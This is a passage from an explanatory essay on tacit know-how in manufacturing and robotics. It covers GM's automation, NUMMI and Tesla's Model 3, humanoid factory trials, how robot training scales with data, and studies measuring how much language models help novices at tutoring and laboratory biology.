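Adding robots doesn't necessarily remove this work. In one German car maker's body shop, the workforce shrank by 32% between 2001 and 2014 while automation grew by 25%. By 2015 the shop had about as many robots as workers. A worker in charge of eight robots still stepped in 20 to 30 times a shift, to prevent breakdowns rather than repair them.

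Most of the evidence for this hidden work comes from the workers themselves, who, like the weapons designers, have a reason to stress how much their judgement matters. A manual could explain the sticking switch in one line, but, as Intel found, a factory has a great many such details.

### General Motors and NUMMI

In 1979 a small Japanese car cost about $1,500 less to make than a similar American one. Many American executives attributed the gap to cheap labour and expected robots to close it. According to *Why Smart Executives Fail*, from the Tuck School of Business, the question in those days was "how many robots do you have?"

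GM spent more on automation than its American competitors. The factory it opened in 1985 at Hamtramck in Detroit cost $500 million and had 260 robots and 50 driverless vehicles for carrying parts, according to the University of Texas' *GM's Plants*. Another page of the University of Texas account puts the cost of the whole programme at $42 billion between 1980 and 1987, while Lean Blog's *GM Spent $90 Billion on Automation* (2016) puts it at $90 billion over ten years. The lower figure covers re-equipping old factories and building seven new ones as well as the robots.

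In Hamtramck's first year, robots smashed cars, damaged each other, fitted the wrong parts and sprayed paint everywhere, according to the University of Texas' *Results*, which relies on a 1991 article. The driverless vehicles often broke down. The computers monitoring the machines produced more data than the staff could read in time to make the necessary adjustments.

GM had meanwhile let Toyota manage one of its old plants, in Fremont, California, as a joint venture called NUMMI. Toyota put workers into teams, reduced the number of job categories and gave workers more power to stop the line when they saw a problem, rather than filling the plant with robots. NUMMI became as productive as GM's high-tech factories, according to the University of Texas's *Failure Reasons*.

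Giving workers more freedom would not have been enough. At Uddevalla in Sweden, Volvo had small teams build whole cars, and each car took 40 hours, compared with 21 at NUMMI. *NUMMI vs. Uddevalla*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, summarises Paul Adler and Robert Cole's argument that the gap was due to NUMMI's greater capacity to learn as an organisation. In plants that use Toyota's methods, teams write detailed instructions for their own jobs and revise them when they find a better method, so much of what they learn is codified.

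### Comparing seventy car plants

To find out whether NUMMI was typical, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) began comparing four plants in 1986 and had survey data from 70 by 1990. To compare the plants fairly, they counted only work that nearly every plant does and adjusted for car size, optional equipment and absent staff. They measured quality with a survey of new car owners, counting only defects that an assembly plant could have caused.

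*Integrating Technology and Human Resources for High-Performance Manufacturing* (MacDuffie and Krafcik, 1992) grouped the plants by how much they had automated and how they organised work. "Lean" plants, which followed Toyota's approach, kept little spare stock and trained workers to solve problems. "Mass-production" plants kept large reserves and gave workers narrow jobs.

| Type of plant | Hours per car | Defects per 100 cars |
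|---|---|---|
| More automated, lean | 22 | 49 |
| More automated, mass production | 30 | 79 |
| Less automated, lean | 35 | 73 |
| Less automated, mass production | 41 | 104 |

The more automated plants did better under both mass and lean production. They needed 11 fewer hours per car among the mass producers and 13 fewer among the lean plants, and the difference in defects was almost the same in both groups. Hamtramck's first year was therefore not typical of plants that bought robots. MacDuffie and Krafcik conclude that a plant must be lean to use a lot of automation effectively, but these averages don't support a claim that strong.

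The evidence that organisation matters is stronger for quality than for productivity. Fast plants with many defects and fast plants with few defects had both automated about 30% of their production steps, but the plants with few defects scored much higher on lean organisation. Lean Blog's *Who Coined Lean Production?* (2013) reports that in Krafcik's earlier and smaller sample, management predicted productivity far better than automation did. In the larger sample, automation was slightly more closely related to hours per car than organisation was, while organisation was much more closely related to defects. The hours measure favours automation because it doesn't count time worked by robots.

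Some of the lean plants' advantage may have come from cars that were easier to put together. MacDuffie and Pil (2012) admit in *The International Assembly Plant Study* that the researchers had no good measure of this for final assembly. The best-selling book about the study used companies' reputations among a small group of people, which MacDuffie and Pil call "hardly valid" as data about a particular car.

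### Tesla's Model 3

Tesla built the Model 3, its first mass-market car, in the former NUMMI plant. It planned to make 5,000 a week by the end of 2017. It made only about 2,400 in the last three months of that year and did not reach 5,000 in a week until the end of June 2018, with the help of a simpler assembly line in a large tent.

Tesla had expected robots to lower its costs even in final assembly, where workers fit seats, wiring and trim, but Gardner Business Media's *Tesla Dials Back on Factory Automation* reports that robots raised them. Elon Musk blamed a "crazy, complex network of conveyor belts", which Tesla scrapped. Less than a year earlier, according to Business Standard, he had boasted that robots were giving Tesla an advantage over older car makers. In April 2018 he wrote that excessive automation had been his mistake and that "humans are underrated" (Korosec, *Tesla CEO Elon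 Musk Admits ‘Humans Are Underrated’*, 2018).

One of the robots, which staff called Flufferbot, had to place a layer of fluffy insulation on the battery. It often failed to pick the material up or put it in the wrong place, and each failure stopped the line. Tesla eventually tested a battery without the insulation and found that it sounded about the same. The step was unnecessary, so Tesla removed the robot.

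Tesla reached its target about six months late, and robots caused only part of the delay. The company had never made cars at that volume. In an interview quoted by the AI Incident Database, Musk also said that Tesla had put too much new technology into the Model 3 at once.

### Why automating early causes trouble

An engineer who programs a robot has to decide in advance what will happen at its station. If nobody has yet built the product in quantity, the engineer has to guess at some things, such as how much the panels will vary. A worker can often push a slightly crooked panel into place, but a simple robot may miss it or jam.

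A jam at one station can stop the others because they depend on one another, so small failure rates compound, as they do in chip-making. If 50 machines in a row each work 99% of the time and stop independently, with no part-built cars stored between them, the whole line runs only about 60% of the time. Someone then has to find out why the machines are stopping, and the best person to ask would often be the worker who used to handle those parts all day. That worker may no longer have a job there.

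Lean plants also keep little stock between stations, so they too stop easily. MacDuffie and Krafcik explain that this is deliberate, since a large stock lets a plant ignore a fault, while a stopped line forces people to look for the cause. But this works only if the people on the line have the skill and motivation to find it. In mass-production plants, the supplier or a specialist usually gets a new machine working, then takes what they have learned to the next job. Lean plants often give this task to the workers who will operate the machine, who can then keep improving it. Many Japanese plants cut the time to change the heavy dies that shape body panels from several hours to under ten minutes, often without buying much new equipment.

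Unlike Intel when it moved a process, GM and Tesla had no working factory to copy, so they had to find out what mattered as they went.

Haste, rather than lost know-how, may partly explain the failures. University of Texas' *Ford's Approach* argues that GM gave its staff too little time to master the new machines, while Ford and Chrysler automated more cautiously because they were close to bankruptcy. The two explanations are hard to separate because a slower company also has more time to learn from its workers.

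An AI could read all the monitoring data that overwhelmed the staff at Hamtramck. That would help when the data contained the cause of a problem, but the sensors would still miss a rough edge that a worker would have felt.

### What machines took over later

Machines were doing much of the work in car factories long before GM built Hamtramck. Jürgens's *Automation and Its Impact on Productivity and Workers* cites a German study that estimated machines did between 60% and 80% of the steps in shaping metal parts by the Second World War. In 1951 Ford opened an engine plant with a line almost 400 metres long that performed hundreds of operations on each engine block. The line needed one supervisor and two maintenance workers. A solid metal block keeps its shape and sits firmly in a clamp, so the machine has to handle little variation.

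Final assembly was much harder to automate than welding. MacDuffie and Pil (1996), in *From Fixed to Flexible*, followed 43 plants from 1989 to 1993–94. Automation of welding rose from 63% to 69%, while automation of final assembly rose only from 1% to 2%. Final assembly accounted for about half the labour in the least automated plants. MacDuffie and Pil also saw plants around the world removing unreliable or overly complicated equipment, including machines for fitting doors and wheels. Some machines failed up to 30% of the time, and plants had to work overtime to make up for the failures.

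Japanese plants nevertheless had about twice as many robots per unit of output as American plants did. Many of the Japanese robots were simpler, because companies such as Honda and Suzuki looked for the cheapest robot that could do each job. Toyota's success therefore doesn't show that a good factory should avoid robots.

Engineers can also change the product to suit the machines. Car bodies need sealant along their joints to keep out water, and applying it by hand takes a lot of work. Some plants gave the job to robots, while others redesigned the panels to need less sealant. Tesla later used redesign on a larger scale. From 2020 it replaced about 70 parts in the rear underbody of its Model Y with one or two large aluminium castings, so robots no longer had to weld those parts together.

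A few factories now run with almost nobody inside. The Japanese robot maker FANUC has operated a "lights out" factory since 2001, according to *GM installs robots at flagship EV factory after laying off 1,300 workers*. Such factories still keep a small staff to oversee the machines and deal with faults. Marick Masters, an industrial relations professor cited by the Miami Herald, says that assembling a vehicle now takes 50% to 70% fewer labour hours than in the 1980s. Some of that fall may reflect work car makers have moved to suppliers.

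### Humanoid robots in factories

Companies are now testing robots that use AI to handle more variation, including humanoids that can walk between stations. The published figures mostly come from firms that make or use the robots, so they may overstate how well the robots work.

UBTech, a Chinese manufacturer, said in January 2026 that its Walker S2 humanoid was only 30% to 50% as productive as a person, and only at certain jobs, such as stacking boxes and checking quality. It hopes to reach 80% by 2027. A person also has to change the robot's hands for different tasks, according to Jacobs in *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans*. A robot that worked at 40% of human speed around the clock would still do more in a day than a person does in eight hours. But most uses so far are trials, according to an analyst quoted in Infostart's *Csalódást okoztak a humanoid robotok,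 de tömegével gyártják őket* (2026), and most Chinese humanoids go to government research centres.

City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes a longer deployment at a Chinese maker of wheel bearings. Its humanoids take 35 to 40 seconds to load a part, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker and as little as ten for a fixed robot arm. They succeed more than 98% of the time and handled over 60,000 parts in a year. A skilled worker could load 60,000 parts in 250 hours, or a little over six 40-hour weeks. The company uses humanoids because it changes products often, and ordinary robot arms cannot adapt directly when it changes the tools. When the robots arrived, they could not hold the parts steadily and needed about 15,000 practice grasps. Engineers also had to keep collecting data in the factory, because oil on the floor and changing light caused problems that they had not fully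 reproduced in the laboratory.

Results vary with the task. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) reports that one industrial robot took as little as 12.9 seconds to thread holes in seat-belt parts, compared with 18 seconds for a worker. In another trial, the same model completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error. Cloth is harder because it slips and changes shape. The sewing-technology company Aitu says its robot separates pieces of fabric successfully 97% of the time, but only for one product and one type of cloth. At one piece every ten seconds, it would fail about every five or six minutes.

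Aitu's chief executive admitted that the robot worked at only 20% to 30% of human efficiency, according to 潮新闻's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026). The article also reports that engineers sent humanoids back to the laboratory for adjustment after a period of training on the floor of a car factory. Veteran workers in chemical plants can tell from a machine's vibration or noise what is happening inside it, which the article says robots have yet to learn.

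GM is trying robots at Hamtramck again. The Miami Herald's *GM, UAW face sudden high-stakes factory rift* reports that GM has installed robots designed to work alongside people at the plant, where it had already laid off 1,000 workers. GM says the robots will make the work physically easier, but the union fears they will leave fewer jobs.

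## Robot dexterity and the shortage of physical data

Because engineers cannot plan for every crooked panel, companies increasingly train robots on examples instead of programming each movement. A robot that learns this way might pick up skills that no worker can describe. But it needs recordings of people or machines handling objects, and until recently hardly anyone made such recordings.

### Moravec's paradox

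In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but that giving them a one-year-old's perception and mobility was "difficult or impossible". People now call this Moravec's paradox.

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have had perhaps a billion years to get good at sensing and moving, so the parts of the brain that do this are large, highly developed and mostly unconscious. Abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. Moravec called it "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and believed it seems hard only because people have not yet mastered it. This fits Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge, since the skills people have mastered best are often the ones they can least explain.

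*Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, a 2026 essay, argues that nobody has tested the paradox. A proper test would take a broad sample of tasks and compare how hard each one is for people and for machines. Researchers instead cite the tasks that interest them. Measuring the brightness of an image is easy for both people and computers, so nobody mentions it. Predicting hit songs or reading an undeciphered script is hard for both, so few serious researchers try. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so they will look like a paradox whatever the full sample would show.

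The essay also gives reasons to doubt the evolutionary explanation. The reasoning programs that impressed Moravec solved puzzles with fixed rules, such as stacking blocks in a given order, and similar programs failed on messier problems. Reasoning about the real world may depend on the older parts of the brain instead of being a separate skill that a machine can learn without them. Predictions based on the paradox have also been poor. Computer vision was a standard example of something too hard for machines until performance jumped around 2012, mostly through ideas that already existed when Moravec wrote his book. The essay warns that robotics could surprise people in the same way.

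The criticism is fair if the paradox is meant as a general law. It does less to weaken the narrower claim that skilled handling is hard for machines, since roboticists have been working on that problem for over 60 years. A simpler explanation than evolution is that records of skilled handling are missing. People write down proofs and chess games, but nobody records the forces in their fingers while buttoning a shirt, because everyone they know can already do it. If missing records are a large part of the difficulty, skilled handling should become easier for machines as people record more of it.

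### How engineers train a robot

A robot foundation model is a large neural network that engineers train on data from many tasks and robots, then adapt to particular ones. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), an account by the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi of its own model, describes the usual stages:

1. Engineers start with a model that has already learned from images and text, so it can recognise a cup and understand an instruction about it. They attach a second network that produces movements.
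2. They train the combined model on over 100,000 hours of people doing ordinary tasks with hand-held grippers. The model gets the camera images and has to predict how the gripper moved next. Another AI model writes captions describing how the scene changes, which took about two weeks for the whole collection.
3. They continue with about 10,000 hours of data, mostly from robots, so that the model learns to control real arms and follow instructions.
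4. For a difficult new task, they add a few hours of demonstrations. Xiaomi used under ten hours per task on average, and its robot then succeeded 75% of the time across four tasks. A competing model managed 40%.

Some developers add a stage of reinforcement learning on the robot itself. The robot attempts a task, a person or program scores the result, and training makes the successful movements more likely. This stage is closer to human practice than the earlier ones because the robot learns from the consequences of its own actions.

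None of the available kinds of data is ideal.

| Source | What it offers | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely | Exact robot movements, matched to camera images | Speed and variety, and usually a sense of touch for the operator |
| Hand-held grippers and gloves | Precise movements from people doing real tasks | The robot's own body, and force and touch unless the device has sensors for them |
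| First-person video | A wide variety of tasks and places | Exact finger positions, and all force and touch |
| Web video | Even more material | Reliable three-dimensional movement, and all force and touch |
| Simulation | Cheap attempts in which every quantity is known | Realistic friction and contact |
| Reinforcement learning on the robot | The results of the robot's own attempts | Speed, safety and an easy way to score success |

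Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, compares teleoperation to puppeteering in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025). The operator has to choose every movement, often repeating the same task many times. In *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* (2025), Rodney Brooks quotes the roboticist Benjie Holson, who estimates from videos that robots trained by teleoperation are accurate to between one and three centimetres. Operators cannot feel what the robot's fingers feel and can do little with the fingers beyond opening and closing them. Folding towels is a popular demonstration partly because it doesn't require high precision, a sense of touch or fine finger control.

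Recording people directly is much faster, but human hands differ from robot hands. Pei (2026), in *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era*, lists differences in the fingers, the meaning of each movement command, the camera's view, the forces involved and the timing. Video also needs a lot of cleaning. The Chinese company XPENG explains in *IronMind* (2026) that a clip labelled "pick up mug" may show someone putting it down, and that people move faster than robots, so engineers have to slow the recordings down. *EgoDex* (2025) pairs first-person video with 3D measurements of hand position, which ordinary web video lacks.

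Simulation works well for robots that walk or fly. Goldberg says, however, that it is notoriously unreliable for handling objects, because tiny errors in modeling friction or how a surface bends can determine whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it.

### Goldberg's data gap

A person would need about 100,000 years to read or view all the text and images used to train a modern vision-language model. Goldberg contrasts this with the largest teleoperation dataset reported by August 2025, which contained about one year of data. He writes that at that rate of collection, a robot trained on as much data as ChatGPT would be ready in 100,000 years.

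Goldberg does not mean this as a forecast, and the rate has already changed. Going from one year of data to 100,000 takes about 17 doublings. Xiaomi's 100,000 hours come to over 11 years of continuous recording. Pei cites press reports that companies have gathered between 270,000 and more than 500,000 hours with wearable devices, or roughly 30 to 57 years. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) reports that another project, Dyna-2, has trained on a million hours of human video, about 114 years. Goldberg could reply that these recordings lack the robot commands he was counting, but developers now train robots on them anyway and add a smaller amount of robot data afterwards.

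Nobody knows whether a robot needs as much data as a language model. Robot models already inherit a good deal from models trained on text and images. A person becomes skilled with their hands in under 20 years, though if Moravec is right, evolution gives them a large advantage from the start.

Goldberg proposes combining learning with conventional engineering so that robots can start paid work early, and recording what they do. Ambi Robotics, which makes package-sorting machines, collected 22 years of robot data in four years this way. Goldberg co-founded the company, so he has an interest in the approach. The approach is limited because robots that sort packages mostly produce data about sorting packages. Goldberg expects robots to progress only gradually from each skill to similar ones.

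Other roboticists disagree about how much data can do. At a large robotics conference in May 2025, six of them debated whether "data will solve robotics and automation", according to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*. *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, a commentary on the debate, raises the question of what solving robotics would mean. Robots that can fold most towels would be useful long before they could replace a toolmaker.

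### Whether video can teach touch

Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the Baxter factory robot, thinks the problem is the kind of data as well as the amount. Figure and Tesla, which are building humanoid robots, said in 2025 that they would train them on video of people doing things. Brooks argues that such video leaves out most of what makes people good with their hands.

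His most vivid evidence is a pair of films from a Swedish laboratory. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, after researchers have numbed her fingertips, she repeatedly fails to pick up a match, fumbles with the one she finally gets, and takes about four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light touch, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Some respond to the faint vibrations of an object starting to slip, so a person can tighten their grip before dropping it.

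Brooks also argues that earlier successes in machine learning depended on long experience with recording the right signals. Engineers spent much of the twentieth century learning which parts of the speech signal a telephone had to carry for listeners to understand it, and speech-recognition systems use that work. Cameras and writing also preserved what people needed to see and read. Nobody has a comparable way to record a touch, send it and play it back.

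The match films don't show that a robot needs human touch. The woman did light the match, although she could still feel with the rest of her hand and sense the effort in her muscles. A robot might also use other signals, such as images from a camera in its palm that show an object beginning to slip. But a camera shows little about how hard two rigid parts are pressing together, which matters when fitting one into the other.

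Researchers are beginning to extract from video some of the information that Brooks and Goldberg thought it could not provide. *Dexterous Manipulation Data from Everyday Human Videos* (2026) describes a method that reconstructs hand movements from an internet video and adapts them for a real robot hand to carry out. Its developers believe it is the first to cover the whole process from internet video to real robot hand. This is progress on recovering three-dimensional motion, a problem Goldberg did not expect anyone to solve in the foreseeable future. It is still harder for a robot to adjust a movement when the object slips than to repeat a reconstructed one.

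Engineers can also record touch directly. Brooks praises a device from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which a person wears a glove rigidly attached to a robot hand. The robot hand copies the person's finger movements and records contact through its own sensors, while the person feels some of the force at their joints. Another academic hand, MIDAS, costs under $3,000 in parts and has 283 touch sensors, far fewer than a human hand has. Pei finds little evidence that a skill learned with one type of touch sensor carries over to another. Brooks therefore seems right that touch has no standard format equivalent to the digital photograph, though engineers could still develop one.

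Robot hands must also be durable. Brooks says nobody has built a jointed hand that is strong and durable enough for industry. According to Pei, one research hand ran for 10,000 cycles without failing, and one manufacturer claims more than 300,000 grasps for its hand. At one grasp a minute in a 40-hour week, 10,000 grasps would take about four weeks and 300,000 about two and a half years. The manufacturer's figure would be good enough for many factories if independent tests confirmed it.

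Brooks predicted in September 2025 that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Six months earlier, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had called humanoids "a few-years-away problem", according to Scientific American. Nvidia sells chips to robot makers, and Brooks runs a company whose warehouse robots have wheels, so both had commercial reasons for their views.

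### Whether more data helps

Results from 2026 show fairly clearly that robots get better with more data. *GE-Act 2.0* (2026), from the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, describes testing a model on 100 tasks with objects, rooms and lighting that it had not seen in training, without extra practice on any of them. Success rose from 17.1% to 44.1% as the training data increased from 300 to 30,000 hours. A second type of robot supplied under 2% of the data, yet its success rose from 13.4% to 31.1%, so it must have learned a good deal from recordings of other robots.

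Robots succeeded most often at the skills with the most data. This supports the idea that a lack of recordings is a large part of the difficulty, though easy skills may also be easier to record.

Human video helps too. *EgoScale* (2026) trained models on between 1,000 and 20,000 hours of first-person video before adapting them to a robot. The average task completion score rose from 0.30 to 0.71. Each doubling of the data also reduced the models' errors in predicting human hand movements by almost the same amount. *Motus2* (2026) found a similar pattern for video from paired cameras, but it measured only prediction errors, so it is weaker evidence about what a robot can do.

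The kind of data matters at least as much as the number of hours. Pei describes a comparison by the Liber-0 project in which 10,000 hours of glove data produced better results than two million hours of web video, with the same later training. In another project, DexWild, a mix of two parts human data to one part robot data worked better than a mix of five to one. *Open-HumanWAM* reports that varied recordings help independently of additional hours.

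Most of these figures come from developers' tests of their own models. AgiBot, Xiaomi and XPENG all sell or plan to sell products, and each chose its own tasks. Teams also define success differently, and some give credit for completing part of a task, so *EgoScale*'s 0.71 does not mean that its robot is better than AgiBot's. Comparisons within one project are more useful because the robot, tasks and scoring stay the same. Xiaomi's headline figure also calls for caution because the company trained its final model on over 100,000 hours of data but tested the effect of adding data only up to about 20,000 hours.

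Some economists have argued that people leave know-how unrecorded because recording it costs too much. Companies now want recordings of ordinary manual work enough to pay for them, which is consistent with that argument. A thousand people who each recorded five hours a day would produce 100,000 hours in 20 days.

### How much data a reliable robot would need

It is tempting to extend AgiBot's figures to see when its robot would become reliable. Going from 300 to 30,000 hours is a hundredfold increase, or about 6.6 doublings, and success rose by 27 percentage points. That is about 4.1 points per doubling. If this continued, the success rate S after H hours would be

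S = 17.1 + 4.1 × log₂(H/300)

To get from 44.1% to 90%, AgiBot would need another 11.3 doublings, or about 75 million hours of recordings. A workforce of 60,000 could record that in a year if each person did five hours a day for 250 days.

A straight line eventually gives an impossible success rate above 100%. Another common assumption is that the failure rate falls by the same proportion with each doubling. AgiBot's failures fell from 82.9% to 55.9%, or about 6% per doubling. Both assumptions fit AgiBot's first and last results exactly, but their predictions beyond that range differ widely.

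| Target success rate | Further doublings and total hours, straight line | Further doublings and total hours, constant proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 6.4 (2.5 million) | 10.5 (43 million) |
| 90% | 11.3 (75 million) | 29 (16 trillion) |
| 99% | 13.5 (350 million) | 68 (more than anyone could record) |

The calculation is not much of a forecast, because it can give either one year's work by 60,000 people or sixteen trillion hours, which is about a full working year from every person on Earth.

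Progress can also be sudden. *IronMind* reports that prediction errors fell smoothly as XPENG increased the training data from 250 to 10,000 hours. But on six difficult tasks with a real robot, no model trained on 5,000 hours or less succeeded more than 11.7% of the time, while the model trained on 10,000 hours succeeded 55% of the time. Extrapolating from the results with less data would probably have given a figure in the low teens. Judging by the percentages, each model seems to have made 60 attempts, so luck may explain part of the jump, but hardly most of it. One reason may be that failures compound over the steps of a task, as in chip-making, so small improvements at each step have little visible effect until every step is fairly reliable.

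Both calculations assume that AgiBot would keep using the same kind of data and the same methods. Better sensors or cleaner recordings could reduce the hours needed, as the glove comparison suggests. But if AgiBot ran out of new kinds of task to record, each extra hour would help less.

### Precision

Industrial work often requires a robot to do one task very accurately rather than many tasks fairly well. In *The Curse of Precision*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied single-task accuracy by training a simulated robot arm, through imitation, to put a square peg into a hole. They varied the gap between the peg and the hole from 10 mm down to 4 mm.

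With a 10 mm gap, the robot needed about 2.6 times as many demonstrations to halve its failure rate. With a 4 mm gap it needed about 38 times as many. The researchers fitted a formula for the number of demonstrations N required to reach a chosen success rate:

log N = m/(P − c) + n

P is the gap in millimetres, m and n are constants for the task and success rate, and c is the smallest gap the system could ever handle, which was 2.35 mm for the peg. As P gets close to c, the fraction grows without limit, and N grows much faster. If the logarithm is taken to base 2, which makes the formula agree with the researchers' other results, a 90% success rate requires about 2,300 demonstrations with a 10 mm gap, about 300,000 with 5 mm and nearly 30 million with 4 mm. The larger numbers are extrapolations, since the robots in the researchers' examples trained on a few thousand demonstrations at most.

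The limit depends on the equipment and the demonstrations. When Xu and colleagues removed the camera on the robot's wrist, c rose to 3.85 mm. It fell to 1.27 mm when they switched to a less reliable program for the demonstrations. The original program moved cautiously, making small corrections at the mouth of the hole, and succeeded about 98% of the time with a 5 mm gap. The new one pushed the peg straight in and succeeded only about half the time, but the researchers kept only its successes. The corrections apparently made the original demonstrations harder to learn from because the images did not show why the program was making them.

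This experiment ran entirely in simulation and used one method of imitation learning. It did not test whether reinforcement learning, in which the robot could discover its own corrections, would follow the same formula. Factory robots also do not need to learn everything from demonstrations. Conventional robots achieve high precision by calculating their movements from exact models of the machine and its surroundings. An engineer could use a learned model to find and pick up the part and a conventional controller to fit it, which is close to the combination Goldberg recommends.

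## Whether AI guidance lets untrained people do skilled physical work

Robots still have clumsy hands, but an AI could guide a person instead. Most people can already grip, pour and push a crooked panel into place, so they might manage skilled work if an AI told them what an expert would do next. The AI would first have to acquire know-how that experts often can't put into words, then convey it to the person doing the work. Researchers have mostly tested these two steps in different kinds of work, with better results for the first.

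### Learning from what experts do

A language model can learn from records of what experts did, including things they couldn't explain in an interview. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed 5,172 customer-support agents while their company introduced an assistant that suggested replies during text chats. Its developers had trained it on past chats to favour replies like those of the best agents.

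Agents with the assistant solved 15% more problems an hour on average. Newer and less skilled agents gained most. With the assistant, agents with two months' experience did as well as unassisted agents with more than six months' experience. The best agents gained little speed, and the quality of their work fell slightly. One would expect this pattern if the model had learned the best agents' habits and suggested them to everyone else.

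*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach directly with interviewing experts. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert mathematics tutors and written a three-step guide to responding to a pupil's mistake. Cho and colleagues gave 320 short tutoring conversations, with replies from both novices and experts, to OpenAI's GPT-4o and asked it to describe how the experts think. They then gave different guides to people who had never tutored mathematics and had each person respond to five mistakes.

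On a ten-point scale, novices without a guide scored 0.84 points below the experts, and novices with the interview guide scored 0.43 below. Those with the model's guide scored about the same as the experts. A guide that GPT-4o wrote without seeing the conversations helped no more than the interview guide, so the model had apparently learned something from the experts' behaviour.

It learned a fairly modest lesson. Its guide told tutors to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, and most of its advantage over the interview guide came from a more caring tone. The difference in usefulness was too small to rule out chance. The interviewed experts had also mentioned encouragement, but their guide listed it among ten possible strategies, where a novice could easily overlook it. GPT-4o also did the scoring, although its rankings agreed fairly well with those of eight experienced tutors.

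Support agents and online tutors work in text, so the record of their skill is nearly complete. A model trained on every laboratory manual still lacks a comparable record of how technicians move their hands or why they throw a sample away.

### Biology on a computer and at the bench

Most trials of the second step involve biology, because governments and AI companies worry that models could help untrained people make dangerous pathogens. The trials measure uplift, which is how much more people achieve with AI than a control group that usually has only the internet.

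Language models greatly improve novices' accuracy on biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with the models also beat experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores. The comparison is a little unfair to the experts, who had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

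Novices using the models often did worse than the models did alone, so they were evidently not getting everything they could from them. On one test of practical virology problems, experts averaged 22%, novices with AI 28%, and the latest models alone between 55% and 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

Some of these questions ask why an experiment went wrong, which seems to require judgement that people acquire only at the bench. METR (2026) notes that by early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model was outperforming 94% of virologists on such questions in their own specialties. But whoever wrote each question had already decided which details were worth mentioning. A novice whose experiment has failed must first work out which details matter, and Collins found that knowing what to ask is often the harder part.

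Researchers at Los Alamos also tested hands-on work. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a common, harmless procedure that takes three days. Five could use the internet and o1, an earlier OpenAI model, while the other five had only the internet.

On the first attempt, three people in the AI group finished, compared with one in the other group. After those who had failed tried again, the totals were four and three. Chemical tests confirmed that three people in the AI group and two in the other had made the right product. If AI made no difference, a first-attempt gap this large in its favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so neither group relied entirely on its assigned source of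 advice. Romero-Severson and colleagues call the results consistent with uplift and say that measuring it would take more people.

### The Active Site trial

In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a much larger trial, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly chose 77 to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone got four hours of training in using language models, then worked alone in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

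The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. The researchers used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate. The first task was to measure small volumes of liquid accurately. The three core tasks were to keep human cells alive and growing, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce a harmless virus. The last task was to measure an amount of genetic material.

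Participants knew the goal of each task but received no instructions. They had to find a method, work out how to use the equipment, and pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked, but they couldn't message anyone or post questions on a forum. The internet-only group was therefore close to a case missing from Collins's studies, that of a learner with a good laboratory and all the documents but nobody to ask. The main difference is that Collins's physicists were experienced and these participants were beginners.

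Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, but so few people finished that this estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% range of 0.24 to 2.62. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result. Two more finishers would have raised the AI group's rate to 7.8%, above the internet group's.

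The results for individual tasks are more informative. The AI group did better at four of the five, and the clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Across all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They did not plan this calculation in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

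Together, these results suggest that the benefit is modest and unlikely to be as large as the fourfold gain on computer problems, although both studies used models from about the same time.

Between the second week and the eighth, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube the most useful resource, above any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may teach sterile technique, or what healthy cells look like, better than text. The models could process photographs, but 40% of the AI group never sent one.

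Using the models more didn't seem to help either, at least with growing cells. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Novices are unlikely to spot such errors.

The trial was also too small to reliably detect a difference between the groups at the success rates it found. Active Site had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Active Site also supplied a fully equipped laboratory, so the trial did not test whether novices could have set one up.

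### What forecasters expected

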